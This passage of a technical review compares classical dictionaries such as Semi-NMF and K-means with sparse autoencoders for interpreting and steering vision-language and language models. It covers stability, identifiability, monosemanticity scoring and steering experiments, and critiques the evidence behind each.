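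Redundancy may contribute more to Semi-NMF's stability score. Fel and colleagues also report an effective rank, which estimates how many directions a dictionary uses. Both dictionaries had 2,000 atoms, but the effective rank was 186 for Semi-NMF and 372 for TopK. At least two of Semi-NMF's atoms were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. When atoms are concentrated in fewer directions, each is more likely to have a close match in another run. In the extreme case, a dictionary of 2,000 copies of one atom would be perfectly stable but give a researcher almost no information. Semi-NMF's runs probably do end up close together, but part of the score may reflect a less varied dictionary.

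Earlier results on image classifiers agree and need similar caution. Fel and colleagues (2023) fitted K-means, NMF and PCA to different subsets of 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, paired the atoms one to one, and compared them by cosine. Here lower scores mean greater stability.

| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
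| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

This experiment varied the data, whereas the 2025 comparison mainly varied the seed. The difference matters most for PCA, which has an exact solution and normally returns the same directions, apart from their signs, on the same data. PCA can still be unstable across subsets, because changing a few images can rotate directions that have nearly equal variance.

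Using uncentred cosine similarity also favours K-means and NMF in this table. ResNet50's vectors contain no negative numbers, so neither do the cluster centres or the NMF atoms, and the cosine between any two of them cannot be negative. Using images from a single class makes the vectors even more similar. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, so it does not have this advantage.

The starting point can matter for plain NMF as well. The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* page offers either random codes or a start calculated from the data's singular value decomposition. The calculated start is practically the same each time for the same data, so using it in a comparison across seeds would give NMF the advantage that Brzozowski and Chung object to in archetypal SAEs.

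### Recovering known objects

Runs can agree on the wrong atoms, so Fel and colleagues (2025) also tested whether dictionaries recover concepts known in advance. They made collages of four objects, such as gems or flowers, from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary exactly one atom per object in the set. For every object, they found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the picture. With SigLIP's vectors, the average accuracy was:

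| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 76.4% |
| K-means | 76.8% |
| ReLU SAE | 81.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 81.3% |
| TopK SAE | 82.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 96.0% |

These figures overstate how well the methods did, because always answering "absent" is right 80 per cent of the time when each collage shows 4 of 20 objects, and 56 per cent of the time when it shows 9. Convex-NMF, the most stable method on DINOv2, may have recovered very little here. Semi-NMF was more stable than the SAEs but only about as accurate. The archetypal SAE did much better than the rest, but it is unclear whether its constraint or its starting point made the difference, because there was no ordinary SAE that started from K-means centres, and Brzozowski and Chung's experiments do not cover this test.

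### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still describe the same picture differently. Suppose both learn the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). For the vector (3, 1), one encoder may return 3 × the first atom + 1 × the second, and the other 2 × the first + 1.41 × the third. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the vector, apart from rounding. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any sparse encoder that uses all the atoms, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

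They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data must produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions. Both runs must reconstruct the data closely, and the data must contain varied combinations of concepts in varied strengths. The dictionary must also satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

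for every z that uses only atoms from two codes found in the data. This requires those atoms to be close to orthogonal when δ is small. For two atoms, δ is at least the absolute value of their cosine, so the first and third atoms in the example need a δ of 0.71. Compressed sensing theory has a similar condition, but it covers every possible combination of atoms, which is impractical to check in a large dictionary.

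Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative weights, the second penalises overlap between atoms that are likely to occur together, and the third replaces the one-pass encoder with an iterative one that runs for five rounds, much like LISTA. On synthetic data with 4,096 randomly chosen atoms, the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.606 for TopK to 0.999 with all three changes. The overlap between the sets of active atoms (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.113 to 0.997.

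Real activations gave a different picture:

| SAE | DINOv2, error | DINOv2, matched cosine | DINOv2, overlap of codes | Pythia, error | Pythia, matched cosine | Pythia, overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + negative weights | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
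| + iterative encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.519 means two runs share roughly 27 of the 40 active atoms per patch. Allowing negative weights made the atoms more stable on both models. The iterative encoder reconstructed best but had the lowest matched cosine and the lowest overlap of codes on both models, a trade-off similar to the one in Fel and colleagues' comparison. However, its weights were more consistent than TopK's on Pythia, where the relative difference between two runs' codes was 0.297, compared with 0.492 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions. The errors are also far from zero, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error becomes small.

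The stability scores for Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF measure only the stability of their atoms. Both dictionaries contain pairs of nearly identical atoms, and a solver can shift weight from one atom in a pair to the other while barely changing the reconstruction. A second run could therefore closely reproduce the atoms but use different ones to represent the same image.

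## Testing concepts by human judgement and by changing outputs

A dictionary may rebuild a model's vectors accurately, with the same atoms and codes on every run, without any atom making sense to a person. Accuracy and intelligibility can even conflict. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final embeddings with different numbers K of active atoms, and scored how alike the images that activate each atom are. The preprint of the same paper gives the average scores:

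| K | Explained variance | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

Using more atoms per image improved the reconstruction and made the atoms less coherent.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the model uses an atom. For example, an atom for grass may help reconstruct the model's activations on photographs of St Bernards even if the model doesn't use it to identify the breed. To find out, a researcher has to change the atom's weight and observe the output. Removing an atom from a picture that contains its concept shows whether the model was relying on it. Inserting an atom gives weaker evidence, because later layers may be responding to a strength that never occurs with real pictures.

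### Scoring how alike an atom's images are

The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues rests on a simple idea: if an atom stands for one concept, the images that activate it should resemble one another. They compute it for each atom as follows:

1. Run a large set of new images through the model and record the atom's weight on each.
2. Rescale these weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1.
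3. Embed the images with a separate encoder, DINOv2, and take the cosine similarity s of every pair.
4. For every pair, multiply the two rescaled weights to get the pair's relevance r.
5. Average the similarities, weighted by relevance:

score = Σ r·s / Σ r

Suppose an atom has rescaled weights of 1 and 0.5 on two pictures of parrots, 0.5 on a picture of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler. The relevances are 0.5 for the pair of parrots, 0.5 for the first parrot and the ruler, and 0.25 for the second parrot and the ruler. The score is (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025) / 1.25 = 0.42. Without the ruler it would be 0.9.

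Because the score includes every image with a positive rescaled weight, it can detect mixtures that the strongest examples don't show, such as the dark dogs that Parekh and colleagues found by hand in their brown-dog atom. But the score is biased against some atoms that have a single, easily named meaning. An atom for the colour red would respond to fire engines, strawberries and sunsets, which DINOv2 may place far apart, giving the atom a low score.

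Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw two grids of pictures, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one atom or neuron, and chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. The study used 71 workers and 1,000 such questions, each answered three times. The majority chose the grid with the higher score in 82.8 per cent of cases.

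This figure gives equal weight to all score differences between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 100 per cent where the scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6 per cent where they differed by less than 0.1, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The preprint reports agreement of about two thirds for differences between 0.1 and 0.2. Most atoms have low scores, so many pairs in a real dictionary differ by these small amounts. The score therefore picks out the clearest atoms well but ranks the rest poorly. The workers judged only whether pictures looked alike, and did not have to name the concept or predict which new images would activate the atom.

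### The comparison with raw neurons

Pach and colleagues used CLIP's own neurons as a baseline. In the final layer of ViT-L/14, the best neuron scored 0.01. When a Matryoshka SAE had only as many atoms as the layer has dimensions, its best atom scored 0.82, so the improvement does not depend on an overcomplete dictionary. With 64 atoms per dimension, the best score was 1.00. Matryoshka SAEs also far outscored the raw neurons on SigLIP and two other image encoders.

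The best atom's score makes a dictionary look better than its average does. According to the preprint, Matryoshka SAEs averaged between 0.13 and 0.23 on the final layer, depending on dictionary size, and their average on layer 11 never exceeded 0.06. A score of exactly 1.00 is also suspicious because it requires images with practically identical embeddings, so an atom that responds only to two copies of one photograph would achieve it.

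A more serious problem is that the neurons' scores are nearly identical. In each of the five layers tested, the average was 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 between neurons. Neurons that respond to different things should not have such similar scores. The likely cause is the rescaling in step 2. A raw neuron takes positive and negative values, so after rescaling, a typical image has a value in the middle of the range instead of at 0. Nearly all pairs of images then have similar relevance, and the score is roughly the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron responds to. When Pach and colleagues compared images with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, every neuron scored about 0.48, which fits this explanation.

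An SAE atom has a weight of zero on most images, so its score depends only on the images that activate it. A fairer test would first keep only each neuron's strongest responses and set the rest to zero. SAE atoms would probably still score higher, because the top images of CLIP's neurons tend to be mixed, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 is a poor measure of their advantage. Scores may improve at low K partly for the same reason, since an atom that is active on fewer images has fewer chances to include an odd one.

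The study's baselines include no classical dictionary, although Pach and colleagues point out that the score would work for other methods. Semi-NMF would be interesting to test because its codes are usually less sparse than an SAE's.

### Covering concepts that people chose

An atom can be coherent without matching a concept that people were looking for. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) check whether a dictionary contains concepts that people have already chosen. They take these concepts from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict human-defined concepts, such as hair colour, and then choose a class using only those predictions. Training such a model gives a direction v in the vector space for each human concept.

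The test depends on the dictionary's concept cone, the set of all vectors that non-negative weights can produce:

cone(D) = {Dz : all weights in z are zero or positive}

A human concept v is recoverable if it lies in the cone, meaning that v = Dz for some non-negative code z. With two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cone is the wedge between them. It contains v = (0.8, 0.4), which is half of each atom added together. The vector (0, 1) lies outside the cone, and the closest direction inside it is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.8 with (0, 1).

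Any dictionary with non-negative weights, including those from K-means, NMF and Semi-NMF, has such a cone, so the measure could be used to compare these classical methods with SAEs. It does not apply to PCA, because PCA weights can be negative.

A large dictionary can easily have human concepts lie in the cone of its atoms. In a space of p dimensions, the cone of well over 2p random directions almost certainly fills the whole space, so random atoms would "recover" every human concept. The test is informative only if it also requires that a few atoms suffice. Rocchi and colleagues therefore measure both how complete and how sparse the recovery is. They also compare the directions of the atoms with those of the human concepts, compare when the two are active, and test how well the atoms' weights predict the human concepts. They argue that none of these measures is enough alone. In their experiments,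 SAEs matched the human concepts best at an intermediate level of sparsity and dictionary size.

They treat the human concepts as only a partial check, because a dictionary may hold thousands of valid atoms that no labelled dataset mentions, and the labels reflect the choices of whoever made them. But if a dictionary of face vectors has no simple combination of atoms for blond hair, that is a reason to doubt the rest of it. The check matters because, as Rocchi and colleagues note, earlier work found that even random dictionaries can earn similar automatic interpretability scores. Like the monosemanticity score, the check doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts.

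### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into LLaVA-1.5-7B to test whether changing an atom's weight affects the model's output. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 64 atoms per dimension on patch vectors from layer 22 of the CLIP encoder, the layer from which LLaVA takes its image features. For every patch, they computed the code, set one atom's weight to a chosen value α, kept the other weights the same, and passed the reconstruction to the connector. They did not change the language model.

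In one example, LLaVA received a white image and a request for a short love poem. As α for a "pencil" atom rose, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Negative values of α suppress a concept. With a negative α for the "knife" atom, LLaVA first described the knives on a chopping board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries.

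For a larger test, they compared each of 100 atoms with a difference-in-means vector, a simple standard baseline computed as the average over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. They tested insertion by giving LLaVA ten varied requests per atom, such as inventing a holiday, and suppression by asking it to describe images with and without the concept. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

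| Test | SAE atom | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion: answer still followed the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression: concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression: unrelated content remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE changed the intended concept about as often as the baseline and did less damage to everything else. The baseline's difference in means picks up whatever else the examples have in common, which could explain the damage. But stronger steering would also be expected to raise the rate of insertion and lower the rate of following the request, so part of the gap may depend on the chosen strengths. The comparison also favoured the SAE because its own atoms supplied the list of concepts. A user who wants to steer a particular concept may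 find no atom for it, while a difference in means needs only examples.

Pach and colleagues also asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in one word, and measured the CLIP similarity between this word and the atom's top 16 images. On a white image, setting an atom to 100 raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase from steering was about half the difference between random and correct pairs.

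A coherent atom does not always give precise control over the model's output. An atom for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, possibly because the language model does not distinguish breeds as finely as CLIP's image encoder. Some atoms had no clear effect.

### How many directions in CLIP can steer it

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how common effective atoms are. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, using ImageNet. For each atom, they set its weight to a high value at all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. An atom's steerability is

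S = average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

where p and p′ are a word's probability before and after the change, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. An atom that moves almost all the probability onto one word scores close to 1. One that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n.

Joseph and colleagues called an atom steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to spreading the probability over about ten words or fewer. Of 12,000 atoms at layer 11, 1,322 passed, and about 100 of those put practically all the probability on a single word. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15 per cent of atoms were steerable. The share was similar for raw neurons, but there are far fewer neurons than atoms. In a sample of a quarter of each, the atoms reached about 550 words and the neurons about 50.

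This comparison shows the value of having many directions more than the quality of each one. One word for every four of ViT-B/32's 768 neurons gives 192 words, which is a higher rate than 550 words from roughly 12,000 atoms. An equally large set of random directions would be a more informative baseline. Layer 11 is the last of the encoder's 12 layers, counting from zero. A very large weight on one atom at that depth makes the output point roughly along the atom, so the test is close to finding which words lie near the atom, much like the naming method of *Discover-then-Name*.

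A steerable atom also need not have a single meaning. As Joseph and colleagues point out, an atom that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally has as high a steerability score as one that promotes two synonyms. An atom without a clear effect may still stand for something the vocabulary lacks, or may have an effect only in combination with other atoms. Between 300 and 700 atoms were active per patch in Joseph and colleagues' SAEs, so many concepts may well need several.

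Their other experiments remove atoms, which gives better evidence about what CLIP relies on. On CelebA, they suppressed atoms for blond hair so that hair colour would interfere less with classifying gender. On Waterbirds, they suppressed atoms for land and water backgrounds. The third task was defence against typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP. For example, CLIP may classify an ordinary photograph as a tiger if "tiger" is written across it. Suppression improved performance on all three tasks, most in the middle layers, and on typographic attacks it beat the best earlier defences.

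Dictionaries other than SAEs can also do this. SpLiCE removed glasses from CelebA embeddings by deleting two words, and both SpLiCE and TextSpan improved classification on Waterbirds. SCoCCA's removal tests also changed CLIP's predictions. These results show that CLIP's classifications depend on directions that several methods can find.

### Steering with K-means concepts

Khayatan and colleagues' follow-up to CoX-LMM uses K-means. One part is about what fine-tuning does to a model's concepts, and the other is about steering.

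The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on Visual Genome captions that mention places (about 27,000 examples), colours (about 21,000) or sentiments (about 5,000). They extracted 20 concepts per word before and after fine-tuning. Some concepts for "bus" or "person" gained only a few words about places, while others changed completely. In a smaller captioning model, the two concepts for hot dogs in the "dog" dictionary moved less than most of the others.

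To describe these changes, they compute a shift vector for each original concept u. They take the images for which u is the most active concept, average the change in their vectors from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and add this average to u:

shifted u = u + average of (b − a)

Here a is an image's vector before fine-tuning and b is its vector afterwards. For most of the 14 terms tested, shifting the original concepts increased the overlap between their words and those of the fine-tuned model's concepts. Khayatan and colleagues also found that shifting recovered concepts better when the images' vectors moved in similar directions, with correlations of 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments.

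The recovery is not very surprising, because in K-means u is the average of a over the images in its cluster. Adding the average of b − a to u therefore gives exactly the average of b, which is the centre of the same images in the fine-tuned model. The experiment mainly tests whether K-means sorts the images into similar groups after fine-tuning. It does not show that a shift learned in one model predicts concepts in another model whose vectors the researchers have not seen.

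In the second part, they add a vector to LLaVA's residual stream to change its output. Their "coarse" vector is a plain difference in means between examples with the wanted output and other examples, so it involves no dictionary. They tested it on about 5,000 questions about images:

| Model and target | Lost original answers | Gained target answers | Accuracy on the question type steered | Accuracy on descriptive questions |
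|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, "yes" to "no" | 828 | 828 | 90.8% → 69.0% | 71.1% → 69.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, "1" to "3" | 215 | 144 | 58.5% → 54.5% | 71.1% → 71.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, "white" to "black" | 98 | 441 | 71.1% → 58.4% | the same questions |
| Qwen2-VL, "yes" to "no" | 900 | 901 | 95.2% → 65.0% | 74.7% → 40.8% |

Lower accuracy on the steered type is expected, since steering aims to change the model's answer, so the side effects are more informative. Steering "white" to "black" produced 441 new "black" answers but removed only 98 "white" ones, so most of the new answers replaced answers other than "white". On Qwen2-VL, yes-or-no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, which means the model was answering "no" to questions that did not call for a yes or no.

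The "fine-grained" vectors are made from the dictionary, and each is the difference between two cluster centres. One of these vectors changed 181 of LLaVA's 204 "yes" answers in a smaller test to "no" and lowered accuracy on other kinds of question by less than one percentage point. Another pushed answers towards "red" and lowered accuracy on descriptive questions by 37.6 points. Khayatan and colleagues found such vectors by trying many pairs of concepts and keeping those with the strongest effect, so the examples don't show how often a pair of concepts gives useful control.

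Only the gender experiment directly compares coarse and fine-grained steering. Its aim was to replace words such as "man" with neutral ones such as "person" in captions for COCO images. The coarse method adds the same vector to every caption's representation, while the fine-grained method moves each gendered concept towards the most similar neutral one.

| Model | Gendered captions | Made neutral, coarse | Made neutral, fine-grained |
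|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) |

The dictionary helped on all three models, but by very different amounts. These counts don't measure whether the rest of the caption stayed correct. In the experiments of Pach and colleagues, SAE atoms did better than a difference in means in that respect. The fine-grained method is still a difference in means, taken over smaller and more uniform groups, because a cluster centre is an average. Its success is therefore evidence that sorting examples into concepts before averaging is worthwhile, but not evidence about Semi-NMF.

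### Semi-NMF against SAEs on language models

Direct comparisons of how well Semi-NMF and SAEs control model outputs are available only for text-only models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* compares the two on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its Semi-NMF method factorises the activations of the neurons inside an MLP block, before the block's output matrix W. In x ≈ Dz, x is therefore a list of neuron activations and each atom d is a weighted group of neurons. Wd is the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

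After each update, the algorithm keeps only the strongest 1 per cent of entries in each atom and sets the rest to zero, so each atom involves few neurons. Making the atoms sparse is unusual, as CoX-LMM and SAEs make the codes sparse instead.

The training data was small: 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini to illustrate 20 concepts. The main experiments used 100 atoms. There were three baselines:

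- 100 randomly chosen atoms from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of large SAEs, trained on MLP outputs.
- SAEs with 100 atoms, trained on the same 200 sentences as Semi-NMF.
- Difference-in-means vectors, computed from 72 sentences that express a concept and 72 neutral ones.

In a detection test, GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the text that activated it most. It then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the Semi-NMF atoms matched the fitting sentences better than the others. Their scores were comparable to those of the large public SAEs and better than those of the small ones.

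The steering test began with the words "I think that" and added an atom's direction while the model continued the sentence. The researchers tried seven strengths, both signs of the direction and eight continuations for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and each atom kept its best result. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low. The average scores for Semi-NMF on Llama were:

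| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (maximum 2) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, on both models, and often matched or beat difference in means. But even at the best layer, the average atom scored less than a quarter of the maximum. Scores also varied widely between atoms, with a standard deviation of 0.32 at layer 23, so some atoms steered well and many hardly at all. Whether the factorisation started from random values, K-means or a singular value decomposition made little difference.

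Neither SAE baseline gives a fair comparison with Semi-NMF. The large SAEs were trained on ordinary text, and a random sample of their atoms will include rare or obscure ones, whereas Semi-NMF was trained on sentences written to illustrate describable concepts. The small SAEs were trained on the same sentences as Semi-NMF, but SAEs are normally trained on millions or billions of tokens. The researchers trained 252 small SAEs to find workable settings, and report that many had either dead atoms or codes that were too dense. The results support only the conclusion that Semi-NMF works better when data is scarce and the dictionary is small. The study left out PCA and independent component analysis, another classical method, because earlier work had found them weaker than SAEs at steering.

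In a separate experiment on GPT-2 Large, semi-NMF found one atom for each day of the week, and these atoms shared a core of neurons. Amplifying the core raised the scores (logits) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other days. The general concept and its variants thus have separate, testable effects, which one couldn't learn just by reading the texts that activate an atom.

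### How far the language results carry over

The method is easy to apply to large multimodal models because they contain a language model with the same kind of MLP blocks. One could collect neuron activations while the model describes pictures and factorise them in the same way. The method also needs little data, which is useful because CoX-LMM has only a few thousand images per word.

The ranking may not hold for multimodal models. The language study used neurons inside the MLP, where a nonlinearity gives individual coordinates some meaning and keeping 1 per cent of an atom's entries makes sense. CoX-LMM factorises the residual stream, which has no preferred coordinates. All of the study's test sentences were text, so it does not show whether an atom learned from words would also respond to a picture, or whether changing that atom would alter how a model describes an image. It also used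 fewer than 500 atoms, while SAEs for multimodal models can have more than 100,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons remain limited.

The multimodal steering results do not allow a direct comparison of SAEs and classical dictionaries, because they come from different parts of the model and different tasks. Pach and colleagues changed CLIP's patch vectors and scored free text, while Khayatan and colleagues changed the language model's residual stream and counted answers and captions. Both studies found that a dictionary improved on difference in means in at least one test, but neither compared an SAE with a classical dictionary. A direct test would fit both kinds of dictionary to the same layer of one multimodal model and steer the same list of concepts, chosen independently of either dictionary. It would also need to tune the steering strength of every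 method, including difference in means, and measure the damage to unrelated content.
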